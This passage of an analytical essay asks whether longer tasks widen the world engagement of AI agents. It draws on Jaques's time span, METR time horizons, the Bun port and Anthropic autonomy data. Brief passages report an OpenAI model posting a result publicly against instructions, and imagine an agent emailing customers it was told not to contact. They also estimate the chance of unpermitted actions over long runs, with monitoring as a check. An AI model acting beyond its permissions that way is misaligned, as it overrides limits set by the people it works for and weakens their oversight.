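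Ide and Talamàs conclude that a firm would never use AI as both worker and solver, because the two would know the same things, and a copy that can't fix a press gains nothing by asking another copy. If the AI knows about as much as the people who now do routine work, firms in the model give it that work and have human experts deal with its failures. If it knows as much as today's experts, it can also advise less knowledgeable people. So an agent might consult one human supervisor or answer questions from dozens of workers, depending on which role the firm gives it and regardless of how long its tasks are.

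This result depends on the copies having the same knowledge. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that knowledge can be ranked on a single scale, so two agents can each know things the other doesn't. One can then try a problem first and pass it to the other if it fails. The paper's model could also describe two types of AI. A company that used one AI for engineering and another for contract law might rebuild part of the hierarchy with machines alone.

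Copies with the same knowledge could still divide a large goal into parts. If a developer had one copy run the whole opening of the plant and others run the hiring or the building work, the lead copy would have a longer and broader task than the others, for the same reason a human leader would.

### Changing only the deadline

To see whether a longer deadline itself widens a task's scope, suppose the manufacturer doubles all three deadlines and changes nothing else. The repair now has four weeks, and the design and the plant opening have four years each.

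The plant opening can take four years instead of two without gaining any more parts. It needs only 25 staff instead of 50, because each person has twice as long to work on it. It involves the same planners and inspectors and requires no new approvals. The company may decide that a four-year project deserves a more senior leader, but that person's other departments do not become part of the opening.

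Of the five causes, only exposure adds people when the project takes longer. Of the twenty outside parties who might come to matter, the average number who do rises from about 14 to about 18. Including the original ten, the total is about 28 instead of 24. The leader of the slower project has half the staff but somewhat more outsiders to deal with, so whether the job has become broader depends on whether one counts staff or outsiders.

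The machine design stays as narrow as before if the specification is fixed and nothing outside affects whether the press works. If the company wants a press that will still sell in four years, the designer or somebody else will have to keep up with customers and competitors for twice as long. In principle, outside events could affect the repair slightly more, but probably not much would happen to a broken press in two extra weeks.

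The high correlations between time span and rank are compatible with all five explanations. To isolate the effect of length in real companies, a researcher would have to compare projects with different deadlines but the same amount of work, equally senior leaders and the same reporting lines.

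## What a long task means for an AI agent

An engineer would need two years for the manufacturer's press design, and an AI agent might finish it in a week. Whether the agent's task is two years or one week long depends on which length of time we mean. There are at least four possibilities, and the table applies each to the design.

| Duration | What it counts | The press design |
|---|---|---|
| Human labor | The working time a skilled person would need | 3,500 hours |
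| Running time | How long the agent works on the task | One week |
| Unchecked time | How long the agent could do slightly poor work before the person responsible for it would notice | One day, if an engineer goes through the drawings every evening |
| Time to outcome | The time from the start to the date by which the agent is supposed to have achieved the result | One week for the drawings alone, or six months if the agent must also get a prototype working |

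Jaques's time span of discretion is how long the longest task in a role takes to reach its outcome. He originally measured responsibility by time because he was interested in how long a person works unchecked, and his first method measured this directly by ending each task at the point of review. The amount of human labor a task takes doesn't affect the time span.

For a person working alone, human labor and running time are the same hours. Those hours limit how soon the result can arrive, since nobody can fit 3,500 hours of work into a week. Labor-intensive tasks therefore tend to have distant deadlines when people do them. An agent can do a year of human labor in days, or spend an hour a month on something due in five years, so the four durations can differ greatly for agents.

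### How METR computes its time horizon

The best-known figures for the length of AI tasks are time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so successes at two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates or times from quality testing. An agent built on the model then attempts each task six times, and software scores the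 results.

METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is METR's time horizon. This doesn't make every task of that length a coin toss. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

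Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Human time at 50 percent success | Human time at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |

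The two figures for Opus 4.6 imply a *β* of about 0.6, and with that value the curve predicts success on about 70 percent of three-hour tasks. The 50 percent figure doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, while the 80 percent figure hardly changed. Anyone deciding which jobs to hand over without supervision would probably care more about the 80 percent figure.

When METR published its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is far beyond that limit. METR (2026) also reported that results depend more on choices in the analysis as models complete more of the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

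In November METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

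Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether multiplying the time horizon by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

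### Why a higher METR figure is not a longer time span

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, published a list of clarifications with METR. The first was that the figure is the amount of human labor, done in sequence, that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI usually works much faster than a person would.

Kwa also pointed out that every task in the suite was self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. METR's self-contained tasks allow a fair comparison, because the human and the agent can have the same instructions and tools. But a twelve-hour task in the suite requires no more dealings with other people than a one-hour task, so the results can't show whether longer work would bring an agent into contact with more of the world.

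Kwa then imagined a model with a METR time horizon of three years and asked whether it could replace a person on a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or do the whole job with no feedback. He thought the question had no right answer, because none of the tasks involved going back and forth with a human. The time horizon therefore doesn't show how much discretion the model could handle, which is what Jaques wanted to know about a job.

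When METR's figure doubled from about six hours to twelve, models had become able to do harder tasks, but this did not mean that their time span of discretion had grown. The agent still received a score when it stopped working, so its time to outcome was roughly its running time. METR says that, on tasks agents complete, this is typically several times shorter than the time a human takes.

Converting a METR time horizon into a time span of discretion would be a mistake. Jaques's stratum 2 begins at three months, which is 501 hours if a month of work is 167 hours, as Kwa treats it. A model with a 501-hour time horizon would not necessarily be ready for a first-line manager's job, because an agent ten times as fast as a person would finish a 501-hour task in about 50 hours, which is well inside stratum 1.

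METR's figure measures what a model can do, whereas a role's time span depends on what the manager assigns. A company could give a weak model a five-year task, and the role would have a five-year time span even if the model did the task badly.

METR and Jaques even count tasks differently. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split them up. Jaques's invoice clerk did this kind of work, but under his original method the job had a time span of four weeks.

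Figures from real work at AI companies come closer to measuring how long an agent works unchecked, because they record whether a person had to step in. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. However, task length is still measured in hours of human labor, and a person can watch an agent closely without intervening.

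Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that projections based on METR's measure are more than 30 times too high for work at either company. Part of that gap may arise because the projections infer a model's METR time horizon from its score on a different index. If he is even roughly right, METR's figure is an unreliable guide to how much human labor an agent can replace in an ordinary job, and it also provides little information about deadlines.

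### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust, and described the project in July 2026. He works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models he used and has published the port as an example of what they can do.

*The Rustification of Bun* quotes Sumner's estimate that the job would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. For a team of four, each working 1,750 hours, that would be 7,000 hours. The estimate is rough, because nobody did the job by hand for comparison and Sumner's employer sells the alternative to human labor. His agents took 11 days, ran in about 50 workflows, and cost about $165,000.

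According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner divided the translation among four groups of 16 agents, each group with its own working copy of the code. The agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every batch of changes went through two adversarial reviews. At first nothing compiled, and fixing about 1,600 errors took roughly another 12 hours.

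Even the running time depends on how it is measured. The translation took two calendar days, but if all 64 agents worked throughout, they ran for a total of 128 agent-days.

The unchecked time was much shorter than 11 days. Sumner, quoted in Willison (2026), says he monitored the workflows for most of the project, read their output for problems, and had Claude change the process when something went wrong. He couldn't have read a million new lines closely, but Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions that worked regardless of language, so mistakes could show up as soon as the agents ran it.

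The old code and the tests also determined most of what the new program had to do. The agents still had to choose how to write it, but in Jaques's terms much of the work was prescribed, because Sumner could check objectively whether the Rust version behaved like the Zig version.

If the goal was a finished port, the time to outcome was about 11 days. That is the time the port took, not a deadline, whereas Jaques counted the targeted time. Sumner started the port as an experiment that he didn't expect to work. The goal could also have been a version that worked for users, which would take longer to establish. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust port since a release on June 17, and Willison found signs of it in his own copy.

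A human team given a year to finish the port would have had a one-year task, on the boundary between Jaques's strata 2 and 3. For the agents, the same port falls in stratum 1. Jaques's measure has the same problem with a brigade at war.

The port also doesn't show that Claude has a METR time horizon of 7,000 hours. For that, Claude would have to succeed on half of a range of tasks of that length, without Sumner repairing the process. Much of the translation could also be split among agents working in parallel, although the compiler errors were harder to separate because parts of the program depended on one another.

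### Raising a shop's sales over a year

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent in January to raise sales by the end of December. The agent sets prices, chooses what to advertise and decides which products to stock. A person might spend four hours a week on this for 50 weeks, or 200 hours in total. Suppose also that the agent works ten times as fast.

| Duration | The Bun port | The shop |
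|---|---|---|
| Human labor | About 7,000 hours, for a team of four | 200 hours |
| Running time | 11 days | 20 hours, spread over the year |
| Unchecked time | Probably hours | About ten months |
| Time to outcome | About 11 days | One year |

The port takes 35 times as much human labor as the shop task, but the shop task takes about 33 times as long to reach its outcome. An agent that could do the port might therefore never have waited months to learn whether a decision was right.

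The owner can keep checking sales during the ten months in the table. Suppose good pricing would bring 1,000 sales a month, and the agent's slightly poor pricing loses 2 percent of them, or 20. If customers decide independently, chance alone moves a month's total up or down by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the owner can't distinguish a loss of 20 from chance. Over ten months the shop should make 10,000 sales, with a chance variation of about 100. The loss is then 200, and the owner can begin to suspect a problem. Checking sales every morning would not reveal this loss sooner, although it would catch a gross error such as a misplaced decimal point in a price.

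This is Jaques's old review point, and in the shop it comes fairly close to the deadline. The owner could shorten the agent's task by approving a new plan each month before the agent continued. The agent would then have twelve one-month tasks, and the owner would be responsible for the year's result.

If the owner instead leaves the agent alone but replaces its model in June with one whose METR time horizon is twice as long, the role's time span is still one year. The new model takes over prices and stock that it didn't choose, and the result is still due in December.

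## Whether the human pattern predicts wider engagement by AI agents

The agent running the online shop has a task of one year, which would put a human manager on the boundary between strata 2 and 3. Someone who trusts Jaques's pairing of long horizons with broad scope might expect that agent to deal with more of the world than an agent with a one-month task. The argument would go like this:

1. Human roles with longer time spans are broader.
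2. They are broader because a longer task itself requires dealings with more people, functions and outside parties.
3. An AI agent with a longer task is in the same position as a person with a longer time span.
4. AI agents with longer tasks will therefore need wider world engagement, which means consulting or acting on more people, systems and resources outside their own workspace.

Jaques never argued this, and no published study appears to connect his measure to the length of AI tasks, so the argument is a reconstruction.

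### From human roles to AI agents

It is reasonable to believe that longer human roles are usually broader, but this is uncertain because hardly any studies have measured breadth. Most compared time span with rank or pay. Generals with more stars talked more about other services and allies, and in the Joint Chiefs' office they also had longer time spans. Some jobs, like the machine designer's, combine a distant deadline with few dealings with others, but a few exceptions are consistent with a general tendency. How much broader longer roles are is unknown.

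Defining "long-term" to include the number of agents involved can make the link between longer tasks and wider scope look more certain than it is. Long-term goals then can't be evidence for the link, because wide scope is already part of the definition. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, calls a goal long-term if it requires "planning over large scales of time, complexity, and number of agents involved". (An agent here can be a person.) A company's ten-year strategy easily qualifies, but a mathematician's ten years on one proof may not. A reader of the essay objected that science has long programs too, citing Hamilton's outline of a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Perelman later turned the outline into a proof.

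The claim that a task's length causes its breadth is weaker. Of the five explanations for the human pattern, only exposure to changing circumstances brings more people into a task because it lasts longer. This exposure can also affect long tasks run by AI agents, but only when the results depend on circumstances that change.

Agents also differ from employees in how long their work takes. The Bun port might have taken a team of engineers a year, but Sumner's agents worked on it for only 11 days. Even a fast agent running a shop, though, has to wait a year for a year's sales. The comparison with people is therefore misleading unless the outcome is far in the future, however much work the agent has to do.

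For some tasks, an agent may need to deal with more people and systems than a person would. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, asked why AI had not automated email even though models write good messages quickly. Answering a message about a possible job requires knowing whether the recipient is interested and when they are free, and following up on a project requires knowing what people said about it in an earlier conversation. The person whose email it is already knows these things, but an agent has to ask, or get access to a calendar and perhaps to recordings of conversations.

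In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) roughly measured how much time such background knowledge saves. They gave outside contractors several problems from their own code and compared the contractors' times with the maintainers'. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Measured by the contractor's time, that task is long mostly because of what a newcomer doesn't know. The newcomer could find it out by reading the code alone or by asking a colleague, and only asking involves someone else. Epoch AI left open how dependence on context changes as tasks get longer.

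Agents might also gain breadth if automation climbed Jaques's strata. Machines would first help with the work at the lowest level, then do it, then manage parts of it, and eventually run most daily operations. An agent that took over a department manager's job would take on the department's dealings along with longer tasks. But the breadth would come from the promotion rather than the longer tasks, as it may with people, because the company could also give an agent a year-long design problem without a department to manage.

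### Three possible conclusions

These objections leave room for conclusions of different strengths.

| Conclusion | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every longer task needs wider engagement than a shorter one | One longer task that needs no more engagement than a shorter one |
| Conditional | Longer tasks need wider engagement when their outcome depends on a changing environment with other people in it | Repeated comparisons of such tasks in which the longer ones need no more outside parties |
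| Average | The longer tasks that people choose to give to agents will be broader on average | Records of delegated work in which longer tasks are no broader than shorter ones |

To test the conditional conclusion, an investigator has to decide which tasks depend on other people before counting anyone's contacts. Otherwise a supporter could explain away a long task that stayed narrow by deciding afterwards that its environment hadn't mattered. Some of Jaques's supporters defend his theory against weak correlations in much the same way.

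The average conclusion could be true even if task length has no effect of its own, because people might give the models they trust most both long tasks and wide access. It could also be false even if the conditional conclusion is true, because people might prefer to hand over long tasks that don't depend on anyone else.

### Length and messiness in METR's tasks

Kwa and colleagues suspected that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, so they rated theirs for "messiness". Two contractors and a researcher checked each task for 16 properties, and a task's score was the number it had. The properties included whether the surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing, whether the task requires real-time coordination, whether an opponent will exploit mistakes, and whether the agent has to seek out information it couldn't have known. The average score was 3.2, and no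 task scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had a high messiness score. Messier tasks were also harder for AI than their length alone would predict. Kwa and colleagues estimated that each additional messiness point lowers the success rate by about 8 percentage points, so the messiest task's success rate would be almost 40 points below that of an average task of the same length.

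Many of the 16 messiness properties have nothing to do with other people, so the link between length and messiness doesn't show that longer tasks are broader. For example, a task gets a point if software alone can't score it, if an early mistake is likely to permanently damage the result, or if it involves an unusual constraint. Every task is also self-contained, so the longer ones are messier without involving more people.

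Two of the examples reverse the expected order. One task, which takes a person about a minute, is to look up simple facts on Wikipedia, a source outside the agent's workspace. Another, which takes a person eight hours, is to rewrite a program for testing trades so that it runs much faster on a graphics processor. The longer task seems to need only the program and a suitable machine. These examples count against the conclusion that longer tasks always need wider scope, but they don't show how common such long tasks are in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that one person or one agent could do alone.

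They also made a task longer without making it broader. The original task was to find a piece of information in documents on the agent's own machine. In the new version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had meaningless names, and the instructions no longer said which report to look in. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but still had nobody else to consult. OpenAI's o1 model succeeded 50 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. The original instructions had given the report's name slightly wrong, and o1 often searched for that name, failed to find it and guessed.

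These results come from models released up to early 2025, which did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones. But on tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group between January 2023 and May 2025, with no sign that progress on messy tasks had stalled. A user who wanted a reliable result still had good reason to delegate tidy tasks first.

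Agents may also have trouble using systems outside their workspace, such as a supplier's website, even if they can write code for hours. METR found in a follow-up that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to see and operate a computer screen than for software tasks, partly because the models had poor perception. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour time horizon for software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes for screen tasks. The follow-up dates from July 2025, and newer models may do better.

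### A mathematical problem

Mathematics offers an example from outside the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal general-purpose model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. According to OpenAI, this model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The geometry stays the same while the model works, and the answer doesn't depend on any supplier or official. A longer search allows more failed attempts, but it doesn't have to involve more people.

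OpenAI's report doesn't include how long the model worked on the problem or what it consulted. The model may have read dozens of papers. If each paper counts as an outside resource, a longer search could be broader. But an agent could also read everything relevant in the first hour and spend the remaining weeks thinking.

An agent whose task is to write a proof may need no outside contact, but one whose task is to get the result accepted needs at least a referee or a proof-checking program. Mathematicians will want to check the proof, or somebody may translate it into a form that software can check. This is true whether the proof took an hour or a month to find. A proof that runs to hundreds of pages may need more referees because there is more to check, regardless of how long the agent spent finding it.

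### A shop for a month and for a year

Business tasks are a better test of the conditional conclusion because suppliers and customers affect the result. Suppose one agent runs an online shop for a month and another runs an identical shop for a year. The table gives invented counts of the parties each agent has to deal with.

| Party | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 12,000 |
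| Suppliers | 6 | 9 |
| Delivery companies | 2 | 3 |
| Advertising platforms | 2 | 3 |
| Government offices | 0 | 2 |

The second shop serves twelve times as many customers only because it runs for a year instead of a month, and its dealings with the extra customers are of the same kind. The number of other parties rises from 10 to 17 because some suppliers fail, a delivery company raises its prices, and the shop has to file a tax return and recall a faulty toaster. These are new kinds of dealings, which we would expect if longer tasks are broader.

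A longer task may not widen the agent's engagement, even in a changing environment. Suppose the shop has a fixed contract with three suppliers for the whole year, and its sales depend on how its prices compare with those of four rivals. The rivals change their prices every day, so the environment changes and has people in it. But the agent running the shop for a year checks the same four websites as the agent running it for a month, only more times. The conditional conclusion therefore also requires that new parties can become relevant.

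A simulated shop can't show how often new parties appear, because its designer decides how many suppliers exist and whether any fail. If it starts with twelve suppliers and none can leave or join, it will still have twelve after a year. The simulation is useful, though, for testing whether an agent copes with suppliers and customers over a long run. To measure how often new parties appear, researchers would have to watch agents in a real market or base the simulation on records from one.

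### What a task needs and what a user grants

Even in a real market, an agent may deal with more or fewer parties than its task needs. A task needs an engagement if the agent can't achieve the required result without it. A user or employer grants an engagement by giving the agent the tools and permission for it. An agent takes an engagement when it contacts or acts on something without permission.

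Suppose a company asks an agent to correct addresses in its customer database. The agent needs the database and perhaps a postal register, but the database login also gives it access to the company's email and accounts. If the agent then writes to 300 customers to confirm their addresses, although the company told it not to contact anyone, it has engaged more widely than the company allowed. An observer who counted only contacts would consider the task very broad, even though the agent may have needed only two sources of data.

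The available figures mostly concern how much autonomy users grant agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, both in Claude Code and in customers' own software that uses the models through Anthropic's public interface. In Claude Code, it measured how long Claude works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then became somewhat shorter. Even these turns are far shorter than the one-day time span at the bottom of Jaques's scale.

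Turn length can't show whether longer tasks involve more contact with the user, because contact ends the turn. In a 45-minute turn, Claude works for 45 minutes without asking the user anything or being interrupted. If an agent worked on a project for two days and stopped to ask 40 questions, the data would show about 40 turns, all of which could be short.

Anthropic's figures on human involvement compare simple tasks with complex ones, not short tasks with long ones. Through the public interface, people had some involvement in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. In Claude Code, however, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People may check a smaller share of actions on complex tasks but have more contact with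 the agent overall. For example, if a simple task takes 10 actions and a complex one takes 200, people would be involved in about 9 actions on the simple task and 134 on the complex one.

That contact may all be with one user, though, so this increase doesn't show that complex tasks involve a wider range of people.

Claude's reasons for stopping are more informative. In a sample of 500,000 turns, Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35 percent) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21 percent). In 12 percent of cases it asked for missing credentials or access, and in 11 percent for approval before acting. The requests for access are the closest evidence in the data of tasks needing more than the user has granted. Anthropic doesn't report whether these requests become more common as tasks get longer, and it relied on Claude to classify the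 reasons.

Users also grant more freedom as they gain experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among those who had used it 750 times. The more experienced group also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. Experienced users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. The longest turns grew steadily across model releases instead of jumping with each one, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious projects probably contributed to the increase.

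A user can let an agent act with fewer approvals even when the task hasn't changed. This doesn't necessarily widen the agent's access, since the user might let it act without approval only inside one folder. If longer runs and wider access both become more common in future data, part of the reason could be that the same experienced users grant both.

### What an agent takes

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a long-running model posted a result publicly after being told to share it only internally, although the benchmark's rules asked for public posting. Such an act would add to any count of the outside systems the agent acted on, but it doesn't show that the task required acting on them.

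Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to do something it has no permission for. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 0.1 percent in each hour of running time, and the hours are independent. The chance that it happens at least once is then about 10 percent in 100 hours and 63 percent in 1,000 hours. A company could lower these chances by monitoring the agent and pausing it when something looks wrong.

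An agent's chance of taking an unpermitted action depends here on its running time, not its deadline. An agent that works for one hour a month on a five-year task runs for only 60 hours, so its chance would be about 6 percent. An agent that works day and night for six weeks runs for 1,008 hours and has a much higher chance, although its deadline is far closer. So a study could find that engagement widens with running time even if longer tasks don't need wider engagement. To avoid treating that finding as support for the conditional conclusion, researchers would have to record what each agent had permission to do.

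### Which long tasks people will hand over

Barak and Edelman give a reason to doubt that the longer tasks people delegate will be broader. They expect AI to be most useful for work that people can judge on its own merits once it is done, such as software or a bridge design. The head of a company or a country, however, has to choose a strategy that nobody can confidently assess until it has been carried out. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against an all-AI firm, and doubt that the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

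Barak and Edelman's distinction is close to Jaques's original review point. They count designing a bridge as short-term work because engineers can test the design before anybody builds it, even though the bridge may stand for a hundred years. They would presumably say the same about the Bun port, because its test suite could quickly show whether a change had broken something.

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less as the horizon gets longer. Sophisticated weather models predict the next few days much better than simple ones, but their advantage disappears further ahead. Barak and Edelman expect the same when many people interact over years, because small differences have large effects that even a very capable planner can't foresee. They also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Male chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, while male doctors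 averaged 7.4, even though the executives earned about three times as much. If processing information quickly were the key to running a large company, one would expect the executives to score higher.

Another argument is about training. An AI system that learns by trial and error and is rewarded only at the end of a task needs to reach the end often enough to learn anything. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, the system will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers can reset a game and try again, which they can't do with a real company.

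If Barak and Edelman are right, people will give agents large amounts of work that is easy to check and keep for themselves the jobs that depend on many other people. The delegated tasks that would take a person the longest could then be narrower than many short ones. Anthropic's data fit this to some extent, since software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions its models took through the public interface. But a programming task can require hundreds of small edits, so counting actions exaggerates software's share of the tasks people delegate.

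The argument from unpredictability has weaknesses. A leader can benefit from planning without foreseeing ten years of events, because a plan can change as events happen. Some decisions bring long-term benefits even if nobody can predict the details. A company that builds up cash, equipment and technical knowledge will be better placed in many different futures, and a more capable planner might be better at building them up. The Swedish scores can't show how a system far beyond the human range would do as chief executive, because they only show which people get the job.

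The training problem may also be less severe than it looked in 2022. Developers can reward intermediate progress, not only the final result, and OpenAI now has a model that works for very long periods. So far, though, the successes OpenAI has reported for that model are a mathematical result and a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. Other people can check both results, and Barak and Edelman expected AI to do well at work that can be checked.

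Companies might also delegate broad work to agents whose only advantage over people is price. Suppose a human manager who deals with 30 suppliers costs $150,000 a year, and an agent does the job slightly worse for $10,000. Many companies would accept a few more mistakes for that saving, unless a single mistake could cost them more than they saved. Others would keep the human manager for the most important suppliers and use the agent for the rest.

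The average breadth of the long tasks people delegate to AI agents may change even if what long tasks require stays the same. As long as users mainly ask agents to write programs that can be tested, longer tasks may be no broader than shorter ones. If agents become reliable enough for companies to give them whole management jobs, longer delegated tasks may well become broader, because those jobs already combine distant deadlines with many outside dealings.
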